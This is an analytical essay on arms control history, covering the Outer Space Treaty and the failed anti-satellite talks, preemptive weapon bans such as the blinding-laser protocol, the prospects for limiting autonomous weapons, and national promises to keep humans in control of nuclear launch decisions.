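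The warship treaties had no inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. Nuclear plants were harder to monitor, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but they raised no concern about military secrets outside the nuclear programme. Inspections could also benefit West Germany by showing Moscow that it wasn't building a bomb.

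Governments reached only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had serious verification problems. The record elsewhere is better but uneven. Among technologies that have few uses but whose uses are hard to tell apart, three of the six episodes produced no agreement: early firearms, early long-range rockets and hypersonic vehicles. Governments had other reasons not to want limits on firearms and hypersonic vehicles.

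Rockets changed in the opposite direction from satellites. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union launched its satellites and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in buried silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American analysts could then tell them apart easily, and Washington stopped asking for inspections in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Better satellite photographs and the roughly equal size of the two arsenals also contributed to this change in the American position.

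### Satellites before 1970

The first satellites were few and expensive, and each could do only a few jobs. The United States launched its spy satellites from California into orbits over the poles, which let them photograph a new strip of the Earth on every pass. NASA launched many of its well-publicised civilian missions from Florida into other orbits. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst found that anyone who knew what to look for could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft's type from public information about its orbit and radio signals.

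Converting a satellite from one job to another was slow. Soviet engineers based their Zenit spy satellite on the capsule that carried animals, and later people, into orbit. But Zenit's cameras had to point so steadily that the engineers redesigned much of the craft. A weather satellite in a fixed orbit could not easily become a spy satellite, let alone a weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore put space technology from 1957 to 1970 in the most favourable group and regard the Outer Space Treaty as strong support for their theory. The treaty is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it allowed spy satellites and so did not depend on telling civilian satellites from military ones. They also cite a 1966 judgement that Moscow could hardly conceal "such a program", but that judgement was about a whole bombing force, not a single bomb.

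The theory's account of secrets also fits 1967 poorly. American officials disliked the idea of inspecting satellites because some were used for spying. The theory implies that inspection should have been fairly harmless, since satellites had few uses. The visibility of a big bombing programme mattered more to the agreement than the low integration of satellites.

### Satellites after 1970

Satellites took on many more jobs over the next two decades. The Defense Department began testing the Global Positioning System in 1978, and soldiers and civilians both came to use it. In 1986 two commercial satellites photographed the damaged nuclear reactor at Chernobyl. More than 37 states had satellite capabilities by 2000.

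A spacecraft's purpose also became harder to identify. Crews began living on space stations, starting with the Soviet Salyut 1 in 1971, and docking became routine. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also get close enough to damage it. In 2018 a British-led project, RemoveDEBRIS, tested a net and a small harpoon for catching space junk, and either could in principle be used against a working satellite.

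Armed forces meanwhile came to rely on satellites to find targets, navigate and guide weapons. That made inspections riskier, but it also made satellites much better targets. An anti-satellite weapon that would have achieved little against the armies of 1960 could badly weaken those of 1985. So integration may have hurt the talks both by making inspections riskier and by making the two sides want the weapon more. Vaynman and Volpe build their theory on the first of these, but the two effects are hard to separate in the history of space.

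### The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons

In 1978 President Carter's administration made a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons part of its space policy. Its officials thought verification would be extremely difficult, because many spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack a satellite. The Soviets demanded that the ban cover the Space Shuttle, and this became a sticking point three years before the Shuttle first flew in 1981. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was a civilian vehicle and would never attack satellites, but they struggled to prove it. Letting Soviet inspectors examine the cargo bay would have been awkward, because the Pentagon planned to launch satellites on the Shuttle. The Americans also suspected that the Soviets might hide weapons on ordinary satellites.

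A common explanation for the failure of the anti-satellite talks is the end of détente, the period of calmer relations that collapsed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled well before the invasion, and that the same two governments had signed the SALT II agreement on long-range missiles in June 1979. Their reply is good but incomplete, because SALT II took more than six years to negotiate and the anti-satellite talks had lasted only about a year.

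The two researchers date a second failure to 1981–82, though their online appendix describes Soviet proposals that the United States rejected, rather than a full negotiation. The proposals included draft treaties at the United Nations. Secretary of State George Shultz cited verification problems as the reason for rejecting them.

In a 1984 report to Congress, President Reagan's administration objected that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. A country could use regular docking practice as cover for developing a craft that would ram another country's satellite or explode beside it. Checking such suspicions might require giving the Soviets access to American spacecraft, which could create "an unacceptable risk" to secret information and harm civilian uses of space. The administration thus made both halves of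 the argument about detection and secrecy nearly forty years before the theory appeared.

Reagan's officials also had other reasons to dislike a ban. In 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme that might have put weapons in orbit, and in 1985 the United States successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon. A government that wants a weapon has a motive to call a ban on it unverifiable. Verification was a real technical problem, but the report can't show how much it influenced the decision.

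The last round of talks is the most persuasive case for the theory. In 1985 the superpowers agreed to negotiate about space alongside intermediate-range and long-range missiles. The missile talks led to treaties in 1987 and 1991, both with intrusive inspections. American officials argued that a ban on space weapons would also need on-site inspectors, but would not accept the risks of admitting them, and the space talks of 1987–89 failed. Poor relations can hardly explain the failure, because the same governments were reaching agreements on missiles around the same time. But Washington may also have cared more about keeping its options in space than about keeping its intermediate-range missiles.

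The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 fits the theory awkwardly. It banned missile defences based in space, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Vaynman and Volpe discuss it with the agreements of the earlier period, although it came two years after their dividing line. Satellites changed gradually, so any single date is somewhat arbitrary. Still, the treaty suggests that governments could agree to keep a particular kind of weapon out of space even after satellites had started getting harder to classify.

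### What the United States has confirmed

No later treaty has banned conventional weapons in orbit. US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink acknowledged on 14 September 2026 that the United States has such weapons, which he called "on-orbit space control weapons" capable of defending US forces against hostile action. *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) reports that he refused to add detail when asked and explained that the phrase was "very well thought out". The announcement was official policy, since the U.S. Space Force repeated the claim the next day in the headline of *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026).

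The United States has confirmed only that the weapons exist and that they are for "space control", which broadly means protecting its own use of space and limiting an enemy's. Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026) points out that Air Force Secretary Meink did not reveal whether they are kinetic, meaning they physically strike their targets.

It is also unclear to what extent the weapons are meant for attack. *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) calls them offensive capabilities, while Meink himself spoke of defence. The Space Force describes them as a defence against "space-enabled attacks", according to *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit* (Dinner, 2026). Such a defence could include disabling a satellite that helps an enemy aim at ships or troops, which would defend those forces but also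 be an attack on the satellite's owner.

Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, suggested to Smith that Meink might mean jammers, which block radio signals and leave no debris. She thinks Russia and China already have them in orbit. Her guess is plausible. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in August 2026 General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, said American forces also need the means to destroy enemy space systems, and his priorities were for 2029 to 2033. This suggests that destructive weapons are mostly still to come, though some could already be in orbit. Meink also mentioned interceptors that would shoot down missiles from space, but he described these only as "flight-ready hardware".

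A ban on orbital weapons that resemble ordinary satellites would be hard to enforce. A jammer, for example, is a radio transmitter, and communications satellites carry transmitters too. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, has no peaceful counterpart in orbit. Governments have kept a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit for almost sixty years but have never agreed to ban weapons that resemble ordinary satellites.

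It is now too late for a preemptive ban on all weapons in orbit. *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit* (Novelly, 2026) reports that General Douglas Schiess, who leads the Space Force, explained the US announcement that it has such weapons by pointing to Russian and Chinese advances. *It's official* (Randolph, 2026) cites a Secure World Foundation count of 13 countries with some ability to interfere with or track other countries' spacecraft. Russia responded to Meink by calling for the "complete demilitarization of space", and China warned against an arms race. A ban would require Russia, China and the United States to give up more now than it would have in 1967.

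### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI, because any sign of its purpose will be inside the software. Inspectors would need access to that software to check a ban. But armed forces and companies will use AI in so many systems that governments will fear what inspectors might learn about their other systems. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that these problems will defeat attempts to control military AI even after governments understand the technology better.

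Much of this matches the difficulties described earlier, such as the drone that looks the same with and without human approval. But as a forecast, it goes beyond the data. All 24 technologies in the study are weapons or things that carry weapons. The researchers excluded components, such as computer chips, and technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and satellite navigation. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so it belongs to a class their study didn't test.

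The researchers had a good reason for the exclusion. Most of the omitted technologies would count as hard to tell apart and widely used, and no treaty limits them, so including them would have made the theory look more successful. But they suspect that no such treaties exist mainly because states had little to gain from restricting technologies such as electricity. Many governments, by contrast, do want limits on military AI. The data contain no enabling technology that states seriously tried to restrict, so the forecast depends on the reasoning about inspections, without comparable failures to support it.

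The study's own rules treat an enabling technology as part of whatever weapon uses it. This suggests a narrower approach of rating a drone or a missile battery that contains AI, and the results could differ. Recent drones are in the dead zone. Air defence systems have many uses but are easy to recognise because they combine powerful radar with missiles. Adding AI to a missile battery would not make it look like an airport's radar, so states could still count and limit such batteries.

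A limit on what the software may do would be harder to enforce. Distinguishability, as the theory defines it, is how easily military equipment can be told apart from civilian equipment. A missile battery that fires by itself and one that waits for an officer are both military, so a high distinguishability rating would not help enforce a ban on the automatic mode. For autonomous weapons, the forecast may therefore underestimate how easy the equipment is to recognise and overestimate how much recognising it would help.

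The sample also gives little basis for predicting success. Only two of the 29 episodes, rockets after 1970 and space technology before 1970, are in the most favourable group. Space technology provides one of those two and one of the five in the dead zone, so much of the contrast comes from the history of one technology. The researchers made the ratings themselves, and someone who gave more weight to how hard it is to spot a single bomb might have rated early satellites differently.

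### Regulating behaviour instead

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to regulate behaviour rather than capabilities, much as Gleason proposed for space. This has worked to some extent in orbit. The SALT agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification. Many people read this as a ban on attacking spy satellites, though both sides could still own weapons capable of destroying them.

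A more recent example is the American pledge not to carry out anti-satellite tests that create debris. It followed a Russian test in November 2021 whose fragments endangered the crew of the International Space Station. Other countries can track such debris, so they would notice a breach. The pledge doesn't restrict weapons that leave no debris or prevent the United States from putting weapons in orbit.

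The drawback, as the two researchers acknowledge, is that other states can respond only after the damage is done. With autonomous weapons, outsiders would also struggle to learn whether a person had approved a strike. A rule against attacking nuclear power stations would avoid this problem, since anyone could see what had been hit. But it would apply equally to a pilot, a gunner or a computer program, so it would not be a limit on AI.

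### What the place contributes

The study sorts its cases by technology, so it leaves out Antarctica and the seabed. The two properties it examines can still help explain what happened there. In Antarctica, military activity was hard to separate from peaceful activity, but governments let inspectors go anywhere, as the theory predicts when there are few secrets to expose.

Inspectors in Antarctica could learn few secrets because they were far from everything else a government wanted to hide. Ships, aircraft and radios had many military uses elsewhere, but a supply ship unloading beside an ice shelf revealed little about how a navy would fight in the Atlantic. Vaynman and Volpe describe similar arrangements on a smaller scale. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt confined inspectors to certain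 zones.

The seabed probably belongs in the most favourable group, because it held few installations and a nuclear launcher would have looked very different from a telephone cable. These ratings of Antarctica and the seabed come from someone who already knows how the negotiations ended, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it.

Place and technology therefore both matter, and a place can lose its advantage. A place can be closed to weapons while the things that enter it are rare and recognisable. Orbit met that condition for nuclear bombing forces in 1967, but no longer met it for anti-satellite weapons a decade later. By the same test, AI as a whole is a poor candidate for a ban, and better candidates are particular uses that are still rare and that outsiders could recognise.

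Timing also matters. A ban on all weapons in orbit would probably have been easier to agree on and check in 1967 than at any time since, because neither superpower then had a conventional weapon in orbit to remove.

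## Has a weapon been banned in advance without closing a place?

Governments have done this at least once. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used one in war and without putting any territory off limits. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, describes this as a major exception, because governments have usually banned weapons only after seeing the harm they did. Three other agreements come close: an 1899 declaration on dropping bombs from balloons, a 1977 convention on using the environment as a weapon, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Their drafters could not rely on a line on a map, so each agreement needed another way to separate what it banned from what it allowed.

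### Bombs from balloons

In December 1898 the Russian government suggested that a coming peace conference in The Hague prohibit dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. According to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, armies had already used balloons on a small scale, and people were speculating about what aircraft might do next. The conference adopted the ban in July 1899. The ICRC's text of the declaration covers balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature". The ban applied for five years, and only in wars between states that had joined.

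The declaration covered a type of vehicle for a fixed period, rather than a place. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the longer study that preceded their 2023 article, explain that delegates feared the new vehicles would fly over the front and hit undefended cities. The delegates had no special objection to the wounds, since a bomb from a balloon hurts no more than a shell from a cannon. Nobody knew how effective the vehicles would be, and a temporary ban let governments reconsider the question when they knew more.

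The second Hague peace conference renewed the declaration against dropping explosives from balloons in 1907, less than four years after the Wright brothers' first flight. By then most of the great powers had lost interest in a ban because, as lagen.nu explains, progress in flying had made them more cautious about giving it up. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the renewed declaration. It was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force.

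The phrase about similar methods was part of the problem, because it extended the ban to aeroplanes, which governments were starting to want, before anyone knew how useful they would be. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, a law article on autonomous weapons, Crootof (2015) thinks that more states might have ratified the 1907 text without the phrase. But the ban would then have covered only free balloons, which a 1928 book she quotes called "perfectly useless".

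In August 1914 a German zeppelin bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. German air raids later killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the war. Scharre and Lamberth describe these attacks as defying the Hague prohibitions. They may be right about a separate rule against bombarding undefended towns, but Germany had not ratified the renewed balloon declaration and so was not bound by it. For most of the great powers, the balloon ban had lapsed before air attack became important in war.

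### Weather as a weapon

The Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977, forbids the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes, such as making rain or steering a storm, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". It does not ban any particular device. The negotiators attached an understanding that defines "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" as months or about a season, and "severe" as serious harm to human life or to natural and economic resources. Any one of these is enough. The convention allows peaceful uses, so farmers may still seed clouds.

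The ban therefore depends on hostile purpose and the amount of damage rather than on a boundary. With a damage threshold, nobody can be sure of a breach until the damage has happened, and the victim would then have to show that the flood or drought was artificial. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

Scharre and Lamberth trace the convention to American worries in the early 1970s about what future technology might allow. The US government renounced environmental warfare in 1972, and the Senate called for a treaty. But American aircraft had seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail from 1967 to 1972 to turn North Vietnamese supply roads to mud. So the convention banned in advance larger versions of something already done on a small scale.

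Scharre and Lamberth count the convention as a success because armed forces have not built the weapons it bans, although Scharre and Lamberth think some of those weapons would be useful. The evidence for this is thin because no government knows how to steer a hurricane into an enemy's port, so states have given up very little by obeying the convention. The evidence would be stronger if someone had invented a reliable weather weapon and states had still refused to adopt it.

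### Lasers that blind

The lens of the eye concentrates a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, so a beam too weak to burn skin can destroy a person's sight. By the early 1990s portable weapons that exploited this were close to reaching armies. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was offering one, the ZM-87, for export. That October the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against such weapons.

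The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans states from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the vision of a person who isn't looking through binoculars or a gunsight. It sets no limit on a laser's power or wavelength. Lamberth and Scharre explain that the drafters avoided predicting the technology by banning an intended use. Armies can keep the lasers that measure the distance to a target or guide a missile, even though some of these can damage eyes, because the protocol doesn't cover blindness that is a side effect of lawful military use. They can also keep dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and which American troops in Iraq used in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints.

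The wording also covers weapons for which blinding is only "one of their combat functions". A ban by purpose can have as many loopholes as any other if the drafters define the purpose carelessly. In 1899 the Hague conference prohibited projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating gas, but a shell that also scattered shrapnel arguably had another object. The ban also covered only projectiles, and Germany argued that it had acted legally when it released 170 tons of chlorine from 5,730 canisters on the ground near Ypres in April 1915.

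The laser ban has held. Twenty years after the protocol's adoption, Crootof (2015) found in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no member had violated it and no state had used such lasers in armed conflict. Scharre and Lamberth still considered the ban successful in 2022. It has no inspectors, and an outsider could struggle to tell a blinding weapon from a powerful rangefinder. But widespread blinding would be easier to notice, because doctors could diagnose similar retinal burns in many soldiers.

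Fear of retaliation probably helps too. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. An army that started blinding its enemies could expect them to do the same.

Critics find the ban's logic odd. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and lawyer, points out in Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* that a laser may lawfully burn a soldier to death but may not be designed to blind him. In an earlier Just Security essay, he argued that advances in treating blindness could undermine the reasons for the ban. The distinction is indeed hard to defend as a ranking of injuries. States accepted it anyway, probably as much because they were giving up little as because they thought blindness was worse.

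### Biology, banned by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention applies a ban based on purpose to a whole science. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no "justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Vaccine makers and hospitals need some of the same germs as a weapons programme, so the drafters couldn't just outlaw anthrax. The convention allows a small culture for testing a vaccine and prohibits a tonne of spores for filling bombs, but it doesn't say where the limit lies between them.

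The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies. According to Scharre and Lamberth, it was building its second generation of biological weapons as it signed, and the secret programme continued into the 1990s. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

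The programme used civilian equipment as cover, and the convention gave nobody a right to inspect it. Governments later spent years drafting a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the effort collapsed. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) see this as a warning for military AI, which also shares its hardware and software with civilian users.

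Whether the convention failed depends on what one expects of it. It forbids making the weapons, and one of its founders made them anyway. Crootof, who judges a ban mainly by whether it limits a weapon's use, calls the convention's success debatable. She notes that violations have been infrequent and that other states condemned Iraq almost unanimously when its research came to light in the 1990s. She also notes that governments accused of having biological weapons nearly always deny it. Even a government that is lying when it denies having them at least accepts that having them would need to be excused.

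Biological weapons are only a partial parallel for a preemptive ban, because they already existed. The United States had an arsenal until it renounced the weapons in 1969, after concluding that they had limited military value. Lamberth and Scharre nevertheless list biological weapons among the successes of preemptive regulation. That description better fits the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned bacteriological warfare when hardly anyone had tried it.

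### Why some bans hold

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of a weapons ban depends on whether states want it and whether they can keep it. States want a ban when the weapon seems more horrible than useful. They can keep it when the rule is clear, armies can obey it, rivals can check on one another, and few states have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth give military value the most weight. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons but are far more useful, so the major powers have kept them, while most states have given up chemical weapons.

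Crootof names eight traits that make a ban more likely to succeed:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering
- it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians
- it is not very effective
- something else can do the same job
- the ban is clear and narrow
- states have regulated the weapon, or a similar one, before
- the public campaigns against it
- enough states, including the important ones, are committed.

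The last of these comes close to saying that a ban succeeds when states support it, so it explains less than the others.

The table compares the four bans and autonomous weapons on the five factors that matter most here. The verdicts are a rough reading of the history, and someone else might change several of them.

| | Balloon bombing | Environmental warfare | Blinding lasers | Biological weapons | Autonomous weapons |
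|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | Fear for cities, but no new kind of wound | Fear of floods and ruined harvests | Permanent blindness | Deliberate disease, and an ancient taboo against poison | Unease about a machine deciding to kill |
| Military value | Low for balloons, high for aeroplanes | Mostly speculative | Modest, with dazzlers as a substitute | Doubtful, because effects are slow and hard to control | High for some tasks |
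| Clarity | Good for balloons, poor for "similar" methods | Poor near the threshold | Good | Good in principle, hard to apply to a laboratory | Disputed |
| Verification | Easy after an attack | Hard to prove the cause | No inspections, but recognisable injuries | No inspections | Very hard |
| States needed | A few great powers | A few | Those with advanced optics | Many | Many |
| Result | Lapsed | Held, but hardly tested | Held | Little use in war, serious cheating | Undecided |

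Low military value explains these cases fairly well, but not completely. The 1899 conference also banned expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body and make a larger wound. Police forces prefer them because they stop a person faster and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies could use them for the same reasons, but have mostly kept to the ban. The biological and laser bans also suggest that verification matters less when a weapon is unattractive. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They regard such treaties as fragile, but the laser protocol has lasted for three decades without inspections.

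The researchers' choice of cases limits what anyone can conclude. Crootof took bans commonly cited by both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons, such as those on crossbows, submarines, landmines and poison gas. She acknowledges that her list of traits may be incomplete and that she hasn't weighed them against one another. Famous cases are often extreme, so an ordinary ban that half worked is less likely to appear. Scharre and Lamberth cover a wider range, with 44 entries from ancient Indian law to modern nuclear treaties, but nearly all of them are attempts at control. Weapons that nobody tried to restrict are missing, though they might have been just as horrible or useless.

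Hindsight is a further difficulty, because a weapon that armies never adopted tends to look less valuable than it did at the time. Before 1915, generals could not know how little gas would change the outcome of the war, and someone then might have rated its value much higher than a historian does today.

There are also very few cases. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the four bans described here can cover at most four of those combinations. These cases can help identify plausible explanations, but they can't separate the effect of horror from that of low value, because the two usually appear together in the bans that held.

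### Could a forbidden purpose limit autonomous weapons?

The laser protocol shows that a weapons ban can work by forbidding a narrow purpose instead of closing a place. It worked under conditions much like those that helped the Outer Space Treaty. Armies had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, just as the superpowers had other ways to hit a city, so few governments had a reason to test the rule's limits. People also found the weapon abhorrent. If a similar purpose exists for AI, negotiators could ban it without defining AI or counting anyone's computers. Scharre and Lamberth recommend this approach for emerging weapons in general, because rules about intent should still apply after technical changes make a detailed specification obsolete.

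In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* used the ban on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Crootof replied that the two have little in common. Of the eight traits she considered, only public campaigning clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons can react faster than a person, which matters in missile defence, and can work where a person would not survive. They have no easy substitute of the kind that dazzlers provided for blinding lasers.

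Armies also value autonomy because it would let them attack with more drones at once than they have operators. *Taming the Terminator* (Chang, 2025) lists faster data processing, better accuracy and less danger to soldiers among the advantages of AI weapons. It adds that cheap systems could let small states and armed groups mount operations that used to be beyond them. A ban would then need to cover more parties.

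Abhorrence is also weaker here, or at least different in kind. Crootof observes that a bullet fired by a robot sentry causes the same injury as one fired by a human sentry. People are disturbed by who made the decision to fire. In a 2013 survey that she discusses, 68 percent of the Americans who had an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons. But the question described robots that make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop" and did not mention any limits programmed into them, so we can infer little from it about how people would judge a machine confined to shooting down missiles.

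The larger difficulty is that an autonomous weapon can serve almost any purpose that a crewed weapon serves, whereas a blinding laser has a particular effect on its victim. The CCW's capability-based definition reflects this. The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people is closer to the laser ban, because it would prohibit one use that many people find repugnant and would not ban ship defences.

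Human Rights Watch anticipated part of Crootof's objection. It conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but concluded that this difference made a preemptive ban "even more pressing". That is a good reason to want a ban, but it doesn't give the states building the weapons a reason to accept one.

### A treaty without the holdouts

Because the consensus rule has deadlocked the CCW, Wan and colleagues recommend that governments stop waiting for those states and copy the Oslo Process, in which a group of governments negotiated a ban on cluster munitions from 2007. These weapons scatter many small bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The governments agreed on the goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting so that no state had a veto, and included campaign groups in the talks. According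 to Wan and colleagues, 111 states signed the resulting convention, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

They admit that such a treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but expect its standards to spread. There is some evidence for this. Scharre and Lamberth report that by 2022 no member had used cluster munitions, 29 countries had destroyed their stockpiles, and even the United States had changed its policy. Project Ploughshares reports that all six treaties it studied, including the landmine and biological weapons bans, grew out of weaker agreements. A modest first treaty could therefore be useful even if it disappointed its campaigners.

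The evidence on the other side comes mostly from Europe's border with Russia. Russia and Ukraine, which never joined the cluster munitions convention, have both used the weapons in their war. Lithuania left the convention in 2025, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the similar treaty on landmines because they wanted the mines for their own defence. These countries did not object to the treaties they had joined while they felt safe. This fits Crootof's warning that a ban is hard to call a success when most governments ratify it but the weapon's makers and users do not.

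Oslo is also a better precedent for how to negotiate a ban than for banning a weapon in advance. Campaigners could show delegates people who had lost limbs to cluster munitions. Opponents of a weapon that few armies have used have much less evidence of harm, and by the time they have more, a ban will no longer be preemptive. A coalition could make its task easier by drafting a narrow ban, as in the laser protocol, and prohibiting only machines that seek out and attack people. But small drones in Ukraine often attack soldiers on foot, so even this ban would cover a use that armies value.

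## Could AI be kept out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons?

No government has announced that a machine may order a nuclear strike, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over these weapons. This is why people propose banning AI in advance from the launch decision more often than from any other use. But a leader's order comes in the middle of a longer process, and governments have made different promises about how much of it a person must control.

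### From the sensor to the missile

The table divides nuclear command into seven steps. It roughly follows American practice, which is the best documented. Other states differ, for example in how many people must agree to an order.

| Step | What happens | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track approaching objects | Picking out launches in noisy data |
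| Warning assessment | Officers judge whether the alarm is real | Estimating the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would do |
| Options | Commanders present the leader with possible responses | Drafting and comparing strike plans |
| Decision | The leader orders a strike or declines to | Recommending a response, or giving the order |
| Authentication | Codes confirm who gave the order | Little, because ordinary cryptography does the job |
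| Transmission | A command centre sends the coded order to the crews | Routing the message around damaged links |
| Launch | Crews check the codes and turn their keys | Replacing the crews |

A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes perhaps half that. A president who wanted to fire American silo missiles before an attack destroyed them might have less than ten minutes to decide, because the other steps take up the rest of the time. Faster software is therefore attractive at every step, even where nobody wants a machine to make the choice.

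Computers have done much of the work of detecting attacks for decades, and officers have had to judge how far to trust them. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

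Military interest in AI is strongest in the steps before the decision. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reproduces researcher Alice Saltini's comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources on the subject. All three sets of sources discuss AI for early warning and for supporting commanders. Russian sources also mention using it to plan retaliation, and describe decision-support software as already in daily use. Most of the comparison concerns what armed forces would like AI to do, which is weaker evidence than a system in service. The think tank sees little sign that India will automate nuclear command soon.

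### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association has collected the main national and joint statements. The last column of the table gives a plain reading of each statement, which a government that made it might dispute.

| Statement | Key words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | The decision, perhaps more |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Potentially all seven |
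| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Those after the decision |
| China, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision, perhaps more |
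| United States, May 2026 | a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Potentially all seven |
| Russia, 2026 | human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Pakistan, in a reply to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |

The most important difference is the word "informing" in the formula that the three Western powers gave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference in 2022. It extends the promise to the sensors and the officers who interpret them, since a president may rely on a satellite to learn of an attack. But the formula covers only "critical" actions, and each government decides which ones are critical. The three powers also promised human "control and involvement". An officer who watches a screen while software rates the threat is involved,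 but it is doubtful that he controls anything.

President Biden and President Xi promised much less in November 2024. Under their wording, software could detect an attack, judge it to be real, draw up a response and recommend it, as long as a person then gave the order. The statement also doesn't cover what happens after the order. Its value is mainly political, because it is the only commitment in the table that two rivals made together.

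The Trump administration's report to the 2026 NPT conference changed the wording of the American commitment. In October 2022 the Biden administration had promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report replaces that phrase with "in all cases". The new wording could be stronger, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it uncritical. It could also be weaker, because one person somewhere in the warning process might now be enough, where the old wording required one for each critical action. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation, and it was probably meant as one.

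Russia's report to the same conference, read here in an unofficial translation, describes Russia's current practice and is less clearly a promise. It gives people a "decisive role", which leaves room for machines to have a large role too. China's wording comes from a general white paper on arms control and doesn't single out nuclear launch. Pakistan supported a principle that other states had adopted and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan has also endorsed the broad Western formula, which appears in the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea.

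The list doesn't include North Korea or Israel, which doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons. A North Korean law of September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. This probably means that officers have standing orders to launch, but outsiders can't be sure.

None of these promises binds a later government. The Arms Control Association calls them a "broad but loose consensus" and reported in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put it into practice.

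### The vote on resolution 80/23

Both superpowers supported the 1963 UN resolution that led to the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. When the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, on 1 December 2025, no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Mexico had started consultations in July and submitted the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta.

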